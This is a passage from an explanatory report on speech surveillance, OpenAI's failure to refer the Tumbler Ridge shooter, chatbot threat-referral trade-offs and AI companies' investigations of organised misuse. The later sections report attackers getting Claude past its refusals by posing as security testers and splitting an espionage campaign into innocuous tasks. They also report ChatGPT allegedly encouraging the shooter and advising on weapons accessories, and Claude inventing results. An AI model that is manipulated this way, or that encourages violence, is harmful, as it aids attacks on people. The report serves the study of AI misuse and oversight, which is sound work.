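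| Review of more than 55 million visas for violations | Press reports of a plan |

Most of the 100,000 revocations may have had nothing to do with anyone's opinions. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces one strike policy catch and revoke*, the State Department also used the name "catch and revoke" for an official "one strike" policy aimed at visa holders who break the law.

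At a trial in Boston in July 2025, a senior immigration official testified that a team of analysts had worked through about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that lists people it accuses of hating Israel, Jews or the United States. The analysts wrote reports on between 100 and 200 of these people. The government may have used AI elsewhere, but here people reviewed targets chosen mostly by a private group with a strong political position, and replacing the analysts with a good classifier would not have changed who was on the list.

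### The government's legal argument

Rubio's main argument was that a visa is a privilege. The Washington Examiner quoted him in March 2025 as saying that the government would refuse a visa to anyone who announced a plan to "rile up" antisemitic activity on campus, so it could also cancel one it had already issued. This is a serious argument, because governments everywhere choose which foreigners to admit, and few people would object to refusing someone who raises money for a terrorist group.

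The statutes also let the secretary of state revoke a visa at his discretion, and courts can review the decision only in limited circumstances. A separate provision allows the deportation of a non-citizen whose presence he believes would have serious consequences for foreign policy. It bars deportation over lawful opinions unless he personally finds that a compelling foreign-policy interest is at stake. In the Boston case, the government also denied having any policy of deporting people for their views.

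The category extends far beyond support for terrorism. The State Department cable told officials to look for people with "hostile attitudes toward our citizens, culture, government, institutions, or founding principles". *Enhanced visa vetting*, a briefing from the American Institute of Physics, describes a similar search for "connections or affinities" that the administration considers hostile. Most political criticism of a government could meet that standard.

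### Mistaken identifications

The best-known case involves Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written a student newspaper article criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. In March 2025 the government cancelled her visa and masked agents arrested her in the street. Homeland Security said that she had engaged in activities in support of Hamas, but an internal State Department memo had found no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public support for a terrorist organisation. A federal judge ordered her release in May, after six weeks. Nobody has shown that software picked her out, and the failure came later, when officials went ahead even though their own check had found nothing.

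A bigger mistake that spring did involve automated matching, though of criminal records rather than speech. Immigration officials ran about 1.3 million foreign students' names through a police database, got about 6,400 matches, and then ended the records of thousands of students in the system that tracks their legal status. Some of those students had only a traffic offence or a dismissed charge. The government restored the records in late April, after dozens of lawsuits. The matching worked roughly as designed, but officials treated a match as a reason to end a student's status when it showed only that the person had once had contact with the police.

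There is no published error rate for the social media reviews. Real supporters of terrorist groups are presumably rare among visa holders, so false flags would probably far outnumber correct ones, as they do with dangerous messages. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS plans to review more than 55 million visas for violations* lists that plan as reported. A false positive rate of 1% across 55 million visas would produce about 550,000 wrong flags. Posts about Gaza are also hard for software to classify, because posts that report on, condemn or praise Hamas use many of the same words.

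### The court rulings

In September 2025, after the Boston trial, Judge William Young ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally chilled the speech of pro-Palestinian students and academics. He later limited the protection he ordered to members of the academic associations that had sued. On 28 August 2026, Judge Noël Wise in California ruled for The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper that said the threat of deportation made some international students afraid to speak out. CBS News' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules* notes that her decision relied largely on the Boston findings. She wrote that freedom of speech "is not the government’s to take" (quoted in Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

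These are trial-court decisions, which higher courts can overturn, and the government won an appeal in another case. In January 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that a judge in New Jersey had lacked jurisdiction over the detention of Mahmoud Khalil, a Palestinian activist and permanent resident who had spent more than three months in custody. Under that ruling, a person has to go first through the immigration courts, whose judges work for the Justice Department.

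The rulings also came late, Young's nearly seven months after the Axios report and Wise's nearly 18. A student whose visa ended in March may have left the country before either ruling, and others will have deleted their posts. The chilling effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the articles that students decided not to write, but The Stanford Daily's account of frightened students is evidence that it existed.

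### Vague targets and weak checks

The same weaknesses made the abuses in Ethiopia and the United States possible, though the two countries differ a great deal. No American journalist faced two years in prison for a post about a hospital, and the American government did not ignore court orders to release people the way the Ethiopian police did with Yayesew and Muhiyadin.

Both governments used a category too vague to distinguish dangerous people from people who merely annoyed them. If the target is "hostile attitudes" or harm to the national interest, flagging a government critic counts as a correct detection, so a system that flagged only critics could have 100% precision. An error rate is therefore useful only if someone outside the agency decides what counts as an error.

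In both countries, the same government decided what counted as a threat and punished it. In the Somali Region, the police who arrested Ahmed and Mukhtar worked for the government whose members the two had criticised. In the United States, the secretary of state both decided which views harmed foreign policy and cancelled the visas. Neither government published how many people it had flagged, how many it had cleared or how often it had reversed a decision. The Ethiopian law requires a public report on whether social media companies are doing their duty, but not on the state's own arrests.

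Appeals existed in both countries and sometimes worked, but usually after the punishment had begun. Mukhtar's appeal was quick, at 11 days, but he still spent nearly two weeks in jail over posts about a hospital.

### What would have stopped it

A narrower definition would have helped, but less than its advocates hope. The Ethiopian law already excluded tagging and exempted political critique, but Ahmed still went to prison. He needed a court that would compare the screenshots with the charge sheet, as CPJ did without special powers. A rule requiring the accuser to produce the exact words and prove who wrote them would have ended his case at the start. It would also have required the regulator to tell DW which reports had broken the law.

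Separating the accuser from the decision-maker also matters. The case of the news site Addis Standard allows a rare before-and-after comparison. In 2021, the regulator's executives suspended the site. It replied that under the new media law only the regulator's board could do this, and the government had not yet appointed one. Assefa reports that the regulator accepted the point and withdrew the suspension. In April 2025, parliament moved major powers from the board to the director general, whom the prime minister appoints. The following February, the regulator revoked Addis Standard's registration with immediate effect for "endangering national interests", again without citing specific violations. Other things had changed too, including the approach of an election, but the government had also weakened the rule the site had relied on in 2021.

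In the American case, the most useful barrier would have been one between collecting information and punishing people. The officials who cancelled Öztürk's visa already had a memo stating that the evidence was missing, so another reviewer inside the department would probably have made no difference. Requiring officials to convince a judge before the arrest might have helped. Judicial review would be slow for tens of thousands of visas, but not for the 100 to 200 people on whom the analysts wrote reports.

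The surest way to protect critics from "fake news" charges is to abolish the offence. Kenya's Court of Appeal struck down two such crimes in the country's cybercrime law, and a court in the northern town of Maralal then ended the prosecution of Francis Lesilampa over a Facebook post. HapaKenya's *Scrapped sections of Cybercrime Law saves creator Francis Lesilampa from jail* (2026) reports that people can still sue over false posts, and that police can still get warrants to search devices and carry out real-time surveillance. Kenya's law against ethnic hatred, with its few convictions and disputed word list, also remains. The ruling removed only the power to jail people for false statements, the same power Ethiopian prosecutors used against Yayesew.

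## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Officials in Ethiopia and the United States punished people on evidence that showed no danger. OpenAI, by contrast, is accused of doing too little before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. Its staff read a user's conversations about gun violence and closed the account, but told nobody outside the company. Eight months later, the user killed eight people.

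### From the flag to the attack

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of 2,700 people, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the police.

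The managers declined to make a referral. According to AP (2026), OpenAI's test for a referral is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company said it had seen no credible or imminent planning. It banned the account, but Van Rootselaar then opened a second one. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public.

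On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed a teaching assistant and five students aged 12 and 13, injured at least 25 other people and killed herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the area, heard from OpenAI only after the attack, a spokesman confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

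OpenAI had collected and flagged the conversations, and trained people had read them. The process failed when managers decided not to pass the warning on. This differs slightly from the warning–response gap in Kenya in 2007, because OpenAI had not warned the Canadian police.

The ban may have made things worse, because it left a potentially dangerous person free to carry on where nobody at OpenAI was looking. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones (2026) that the company seemed to be limiting its own risk, and a threat-assessment specialist said that people often work around account bans. Van Rootselaar did so by moving to a second account, a case of displacement within a single service.

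Most of what she wrote in June 2025 is still unknown. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Some of the chats have since reached journalists. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot's advice: "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." A later press report alleges that ChatGPT gave her advice on 3D-printed weapons accessories and took part in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If those conversations were on the second account, the worst evidence dates from after the ban.

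### What the police already knew

There were warning signs before the chats. Police had gone to the family's home in 2023 after Van Rootselaar started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. They had also once confiscated guns from the house and later returned them, though she did not use those guns in the attack. Mother Jones reports that she had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) mentions Reddit posts about guns and a game she apparently made on Roblox, a platform popular with children, that simulated a mass shooting in a mall.

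This history supports both sides of the argument about referral. The police knew about the fire and the guns but not the chats, and OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew only about the chats. Threat-assessment teams of mental-health and police specialists exist to combine such information, and a call from OpenAI might have led someone to do that. But the police had already dealt with an unstable teenager in a house with guns, and had given the guns back. A report that she had described shootings to a chatbot might not have changed their minds.

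### The old rule and the new one

OpenAI published a summary of its rules in August 2025, two months after the ban. Reviewers could refer a case to law enforcement if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. They did not refer users who threatened only to harm themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

After the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives. On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the ministers that the criteria were now more flexible, because a user might pose a risk without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. This implies that reviewers had previously expected to see all three. A user who threatens to shoot his manager on Friday with his father's rifle mentions each of them, but a user could return to imagined shootings day after day without mentioning any.

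| | Summer 2025 | After the shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Test for telling the police | Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Target, means and timing | Expected, by implication | Not essential |
| Who reviews the case | A small team trained on OpenAI's policies | Trained staff, with mental-health and behavioural experts for hard cases |
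| Canadian police | No dedicated contact | Direct contact promised |

O'Leary also promised better detection of banned users who return and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

She dated part of this work to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have begun loosening its criteria before the shooting. If so, reviewing the accounts it had recently banned for violence might have found this one. O'Leary mentions no such review.

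OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the current procedure. Automated tools, including classifiers and blocklists, flag conversations or accounts. A trained reviewer reads each flagged case in context and dismisses it, acts against the account or escalates it. Escalated cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. Users can appeal against a ban, but the post describes no appeal against a referral to the police.

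The new rule still uses the word "imminent." An attack eight months away isn't imminent in any ordinary sense, so the managers may have applied the old rule correctly in June 2025. If so, the fault lay in the rule, which suits emergencies better than dangers that build over months. Whether the new rule differs in practice depends on how loosely reviewers now interpret "imminent."

### An illustrative example with a billion users

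Lowering the threshold is difficult because so many users are harmless. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its classifier has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, far better than any of the hate-speech classifiers in Nigeria and Kenya.

The classifier flags 99 of the 100 attackers. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,900 users, which is about a million people, so about one flag in 10,000 is correct. If the company wants one referral in ten to be right, it can make at most nine false referrals for each true one, or 891 in all. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

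| False positive rate | Attackers flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |

In theory, human reviewers can supply the missing accuracy. If they wrongly pass on one in 1,000 of the million harmless users and recognise 90% of the attackers, they make about 1,000 false referrals and 89 true ones, a precision of 8%. At five minutes a case, this would take about 500 people a month. The reviewers would also have to be extremely good, because the cases the software gets wrong are the hard ones, such as a novelist's murder scene or the rant of someone who has just lost a job. If they wrongly passed on one in 100 harmless users, they would make 10,000 false referrals, and precision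 would fall below 1%.

OpenAI's actual review team seems to be much smaller. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

A recall of 99% is also generous. Mother Jones describes two other attackers who used ChatGPT heavily. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and the alleged shooter had asked the chatbot when the student union would be busiest and what happens to school shooters in court. OpenAI identified his account only after it learned of the attack. A boy in Finland made hundreds of queries over nearly four months before he stabbed three girls at his school. Van Rootselaar is the only one of the three whom OpenAI has said it flagged beforehand. Three cases that made the news can't support an estimate of recall, but this pattern would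 be unlikely if the system caught nearly everyone.

The example also depends on its base rate. If the company looks for anyone planning serious violence, including against a partner or relative, there might be 10,000 such users among the billion instead of 100. With the same classifier, about one in 100 flags would then be correct, instead of one in 10,000. Looking for all serious violence is easier to do accurately than looking only for mass shootings, and it probably prevents more deaths.

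### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September, and that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. The company also did not name the countries involved or say how many referrals led to arrests.

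Even so, the total shows that OpenAI is evidently not flooding the police with reports. Mother Jones put ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million in April, so OpenAI referred about one in four million of them that quarter. Even if every referral had been a mistake, the false positive rate would have been below the one in a million that the example calls for. But a company that missed nearly every dangerous user could also make 200 referrals.

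OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests, so governments still asked OpenAI for data more often than it volunteered a case. *Trust & transparency* also lists 126,597 child-safety reports to an American clearing house in those six months, more than 300 times as many per quarter as OpenAI's violence referrals. One reason is that software can match known abuse images against a list, which it cannot do with threats. Another is that American law requires companies to report abuse images that they find.

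The best-documented referral involved a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. He told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. Deputies visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of his harassment and threats. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation and no prison time.

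This is about as good as a referral gets, because the police checked the chats against evidence from the person at risk. It is still unclear whether he would have attacked her. According to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, he had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. 박 also dates the threat to March. If so, his deadline passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the file.

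A Brazilian case is more doubtful. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI told the FBI that he had discussed, over two months, killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida file also lacked the replies, which could show whether a user was taking part in a story and whether the chatbot had encouraged him.

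Other companies have also begun to refer users to the police. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported two conversations within six weeks, according to the consultant Brinsa (2026) in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. One involved an alleged threat to Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa adds that the company has published no threshold for such reports.

### Reasons to report more

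The main reason to lower the threshold is that a missed case can end in deaths. Suppose, again for illustration, that one in 100 referred users would go on to attack someone, and that a police visit prevents one in four of those attacks. The police would make 400 visits for each attack they prevented. Most people would accept 400 visits to save even one life if each meant two officers talking to a worried family, but fewer would accept 400 armed raids.

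People who plan shootings often reveal their intentions beforehand, which threat assessors call leakage. When this happens on social media, a classmate or relative may notice and report it, but only the AI company can see it in a private conversation with a chatbot.

Courts have faced a similar problem with therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many American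 states now have some version of this duty, often called the duty to warn.

The comparison supports the employees who wanted to call the police, since even a therapist's duty of confidentiality gave way when a life was at risk. But the comparison is imperfect. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients, knows them and can ask follow-up questions, and so has a much higher base rate and much better evidence than a company does. California's current statute also applies only when a patient has threatened a reasonably identifiable victim. If the June chats named nobody, as OpenAI's account suggests, a duty copied from that statute would not have required a report.

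The Tarasoff case is also a reminder that telling the police isn't enough. The psychologist did so, and the police let Poddar go.

A company has gentler options than calling the police. OpenAI already alerts parents in rare cases when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. If it sent similar alerts about violent fixation, it could accept many more false alarms than if it called the police, as Sisi ni Amani could with its text messages in Kenya. A parent may also know about the fire, the hospital stay and the guns. But some users would be in danger if their families knew what they had written, and in Tumbler Ridge the shooter's first victims were relatives.

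### Reasons to report less

People talk to chatbots about violence for many ordinary reasons. OpenAI's April post mentions fiction, history, politics, and fear or anger about the news. Some users describe a violent thought because it frightens them. A reviewer has only text, often in a second language or unfamiliar slang, to distinguish these people from attackers. As the example above shows, even a small error rate would flag many harmless users.

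Privacy is the most general objection. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?*, the interviewer calls automatic reporting to the police "more complicated than it sounds" and discusses it with Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. Signal's staff cannot read its encrypted messages, so crimes almost certainly happen there without their knowledge. Many people accept that in exchange for private communication. OpenAI can read its users' conversations, and it is hard to argue that employees who have read a threat should do nothing. Privacy is a stronger argument against reading so many conversations in the first place.

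Being reported to the police can also harm people. When the Journal asked about its decision, OpenAI said that involving the police unnecessarily could distress people and their families. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that police have often responded badly to reports. Whether the Brazilian farmer's 54 days in custody were a necessary precaution or a serious injustice depends on whether he was dangerous. The risk also depends on which police force receives the report. A referral to the officers who jailed Mukhtar Sheikh Mohammed over posts about a hospital would put almost anyone at risk, and OpenAI has not said whether there are governments it won't report users to.

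The most worrying objection is that reporting could increase violence. If users learn that a chatbot may call the police, those who want help controlling a violent impulse may stop talking about it. Limited evidence from therapy supports this concern. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided the most dangerous ones. The estimate depends on the states being otherwise comparable, and a chatbot isn't a therapist, so the study is a reason to look for this effect but doesn't prove it exists.

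OpenAI's exemption for self-harm is presumably meant to keep people talking. But suicidal feelings are a core factor in many mass shootings, so the same person may fall under both rules. Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal thoughts, as did the alleged Florida State shooter, according to his chats.

Finally, determined attackers can open a new account, switch chatbots or run a model on their own computer. Mother Jones reports that more than nine million people already use ChatGPT through business plans, which largely keep OpenAI from seeing their conversations. One threat assessor who had seen half a dozen cases involving chatbots said that most concerned possible workplace violence.

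### Lawsuits and legislation

Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old, suffered a permanent brain injury from the gunfire, and her mother sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026. Families filed seven more suits in California in April, and another 30 followed, according to a news report on the website of the law firm Edelson. The provincial government sued in San Francisco on 21 September. OpenAI has asked the court there to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that the witnesses and records are mostly in British Columbia and that the case concerns Canadian police, health services and gun laws. No court has yet tested the allegations.

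The province claims that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused. It argues in its filing that one phone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". The word "could" is appropriate because the police's earlier dealings with Van Rootselaar make it difficult to connect the missing call to the deaths, as the province will have to do. Gebala's family also claims that ChatGPT helped plan the attack. That claim depends on what the chatbot wrote, not on whether anyone should have called the police, so the reported chats could matter more to it.

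Canada had no law in April 2026 that required AI companies to report threats, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). The government had introduced a bill to help police obtain data from foreign companies, but it did not require companies to share anything unprompted. OpenAI's commitments were voluntary, and the company could reverse any of them. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said that the commitments "do not go far enough", and officials were reviewing the reporting rules.

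Elsewhere, the law more often permits reporting than requires it. American law lets a company give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and Canada's federal privacy law has a similar exception for emergencies. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring hosting services that suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the authorities promptly. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

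The Next Web identifies a problem: the same company sets the rule, applies it and faces no outside check. A legal duty could solve this, but it would need careful wording. If the law punishes only missed threats, companies will protect themselves by reporting nearly everything, and the police will have to sort through the million harmless users. If the duty covers only threats that a company has read, companies will have a reason to read less. A law could avoid both problems by requiring companies to follow a reasonable review process and publish figures on its results, instead of reporting every alarming conversation.

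### What hindsight can show

The Next Web concludes that OpenAI's managers got the decision "catastrophically wrong". Hindsight supports some criticisms. The automated system flagged the right account, the employees who wanted to call the police judged this user better than their managers did, and the ban failed to keep her off ChatGPT. These points hold regardless of what the police would have done. Altman apologised in April for the failure to alert the police.

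But one famous case can't show that the managers' rule was worse overall. The judgement of the employees who urged a referral looks excellent if Van Rootselaar's was the only account they wanted to report that summer, but much less impressive if they also wanted to report hundreds of users who never hurt anyone. OpenAI could count those cases but has not published a number.

O'Leary's assurance that the new criteria would catch this account has the same weakness. She gave it 16 days after the shooting, when OpenAI knew which account the criteria had to catch. It would be more useful to know how many of the other accounts OpenAI banned for violence in June 2025 would also be referred to police under the new criteria. If the answer is 20, the change adds little work and OpenAI should have made it sooner. If it is 20,000, the police could not have investigated them all and might have overlooked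 Van Rootselaar's.

In a fairer test, OpenAI could give outside threat assessors a random sample of the accounts it has banned for violence, mixed with accounts of people who later attacked someone, and ask which they would refer to the police without telling them the outcomes. The results would show how many harmless people are referred for every attacker caught at each threshold. The test would need strict privacy rules, and it would have to use police records to include attackers whom OpenAI never flagged.

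OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027. According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, and it will decide which findings are meaningful. Its newest measures do not involve the police. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause accounts after several such chats. A paused account does an innocent user much less harm than a police visit, so OpenAI can set a lower threshold for these measures. But Van Rootselaar got around a permanent ban, and a pause would have been no harder to evade.

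## How AI companies investigate hacking and other organised misuse

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's reviewers had to judge one person's conversations. Hackers, scammers and propaganda teams are harder to recognise because they split their work into requests that look routine and often spread them over many accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all investigate such groups, and in 2026 each published reports on this work that covered its successes at length and its mistakes only briefly.

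### From a request to a ban

According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), classifiers automatically score requests as a first check, and Anthropic blocks some outright on its most capable models, such as requests for help with ransomware. Google says it uses classifiers for its Gemini models, builds protections into the models themselves and disables malicious accounts.

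Checking requests one at a time would miss many operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. In two weeks they talked to at least 25,000 users, who thought they were talking to humans. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and did not reveal the fraud.

Investigators therefore look for accounts run by the same person or group, using signs such as shared servers, similar sign-up details and nearly identical instructions. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, but his software always requested the same batch of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions.

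Combining signs helps with the problem of rare events. Suppose that 100 of a million accounts are malicious, and that each of three signs appears in half of the malicious accounts and 1% of the harmless ones. If the signs are independent of each other, the result is:

| Signs required | Malicious accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
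| Two | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| All three | 12 or 13 | 1 | 93% |

Three weak signs together are strong evidence, but investigators who require all three miss seven of every eight malicious accounts. In practice, signs are also seldom independent. Anthropic found Iranian state propagandists using VPNs, which hide a user's location, and foreign phone numbers to get round its block on Iran. An Iranian dissident would use both for the same reason, so finding both is not much stronger evidence than finding one.

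Human investigators then read the activity, compare it with public records and try to identify the organisation behind it. They ban the accounts and write new detection rules in case the group returns. When they judge it appropriate, they also warn victims and send governments and other companies "indicators", which are details such as web addresses and account names that others can use to recognise the same group.

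### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known investigation began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed unusual activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

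Claude is trained to refuse such work, so the operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. They were eventually detected because the activity went on for so long.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its findings in November and said it had improved its classifiers and was prototyping systems to detect automated attacks earlier.

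As early warning, the result was mixed. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, so the warning came too late for those victims. It may have protected some of the other targets, but Anthropic did not say how many attacks the bans interrupted and how many had already failed against the targets' own defences. It also gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took.

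The response was still better than Kenya's in 2007. Anthropic could close the accounts itself, without having to persuade a police commander to act, and the organisations it warned had good reason to use the information. But the phrase "as appropriate" leaves it unclear whether Anthropic warned all of the roughly 30 organisations.

### What outsiders doubted

Anthropic said that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, and security researchers quickly questioned this. Dan Goodin collected several of their objections that month in an Ars Technica article, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*. Some found it odd that attackers could get so much out of a model that often frustrated ordinary users. Others pointed out that the group had relied on familiar, freely available tools. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic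 of frightening people to get regulation that would hurt its competitors.

Anthropic estimated the percentage from the pace and volume of requests, but did not publish the calculation. It also had to correct its first announcement, which had put the peak at thousands of requests per second instead of several. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes invented results or claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output, which also suggests some caution.

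Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators, which matters more for monitoring than how much of the work software did. Without indicators, a company that feared it had been a target could not search its own records for signs of the attack. Independent researchers could not check Anthropic's account either, and had to trust a firm that sells the model and markets its safety.

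The September 2026 findings are easier to check. Anthropic published indicators for many of its cases, and parts of some cases have outside support. In July, for example, Microsoft separately described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic links to a Russian espionage group. This makes it harder to dismiss all such reports as marketing, though it doesn't prove the account of GTG-1002.

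### The 2026 reports

What each company can find depends on what it can see.

| Company | Where it looks | A case from 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude accounts, with tips from others | A Kenyan account producing fake grassroots posts | Account and organisation banned |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT accounts and the public web | Russian accounts promoting a fake Israel-based think tank | Accounts banned |
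| Google | Gemini, its own research and its work for hacked clients | An automated hacking system on an exposed server | Findings published |

The Kenyan case began with a warning from OpenAI about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban. Anthropic then found an account that had asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look spontaneous. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic thinks the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but found no evidence that the government was involved. The account also used this method to advertise shops.

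None of these posts called for violence, so Umati would have ignored them. An official following social media for signs of tension could still mistake 50 tweets from one marketer for the anger or contentment of 50 Kenyans. Such findings are useful to election monitors, but Anthropic mentions sharing indicators with other companies and researchers more often than with the public bodies that run elections.

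Outsiders brought to light two of the nine influence operations that Anthropic described in September, the Kenyan one and a Russian one in the Central African Republic that researchers at All Eyes on Wagner had reported. Anthropic's own systems had evidently not caught either before the tips. These cases are too few to estimate what share of misuse the systems catch, but they show that outside information can reveal what a company has missed.

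Anthropic also says that most of the influence content it found drew little genuine attention, partly because it can catch operations while they are still being prepared. This is hard to verify, because a threat that fails on its own leaves the same record as one that was prevented. Umati had the same difficulty in 2013. Early disruption is an unconvincing explanation for one network, run by a French advertising agency, which had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Hardly anyone seems to have read them, which suggests that the operation failed on its own.

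OpenAI's investigations often widen as Anthropic's do. The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to the fake think tank, its copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a second fake research centre, in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know that Russians ran it. A monitor who treated everyone connected with the centre as an agent would have accused innocent people.

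Google has a different advantage, because its investigators also help organisations that have been hacked. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on that work as well as on Gemini. The November edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), also covers tools that Google does not make. Its main discovery was exploit_agent, a system that could attack computers lacking a security update and did not need a hacker to direct each step. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that such tools leave a lot of traces because they favour speed over stealth. That is encouraging, since victims can look for traces on their own networks whatever model the attackers used.

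Researchers found stolen data on the exploit_agent server, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Google has also been vague about its monitoring. When a reporter asked how it monitors the use of Gemini, a spokesperson listed measures such as hiding suspicious links (iTnews, *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*). Most of these measures protect Gemini's users from being tricked by others and do not explain how Google finds users who misuse Gemini.

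### When a request has two uses

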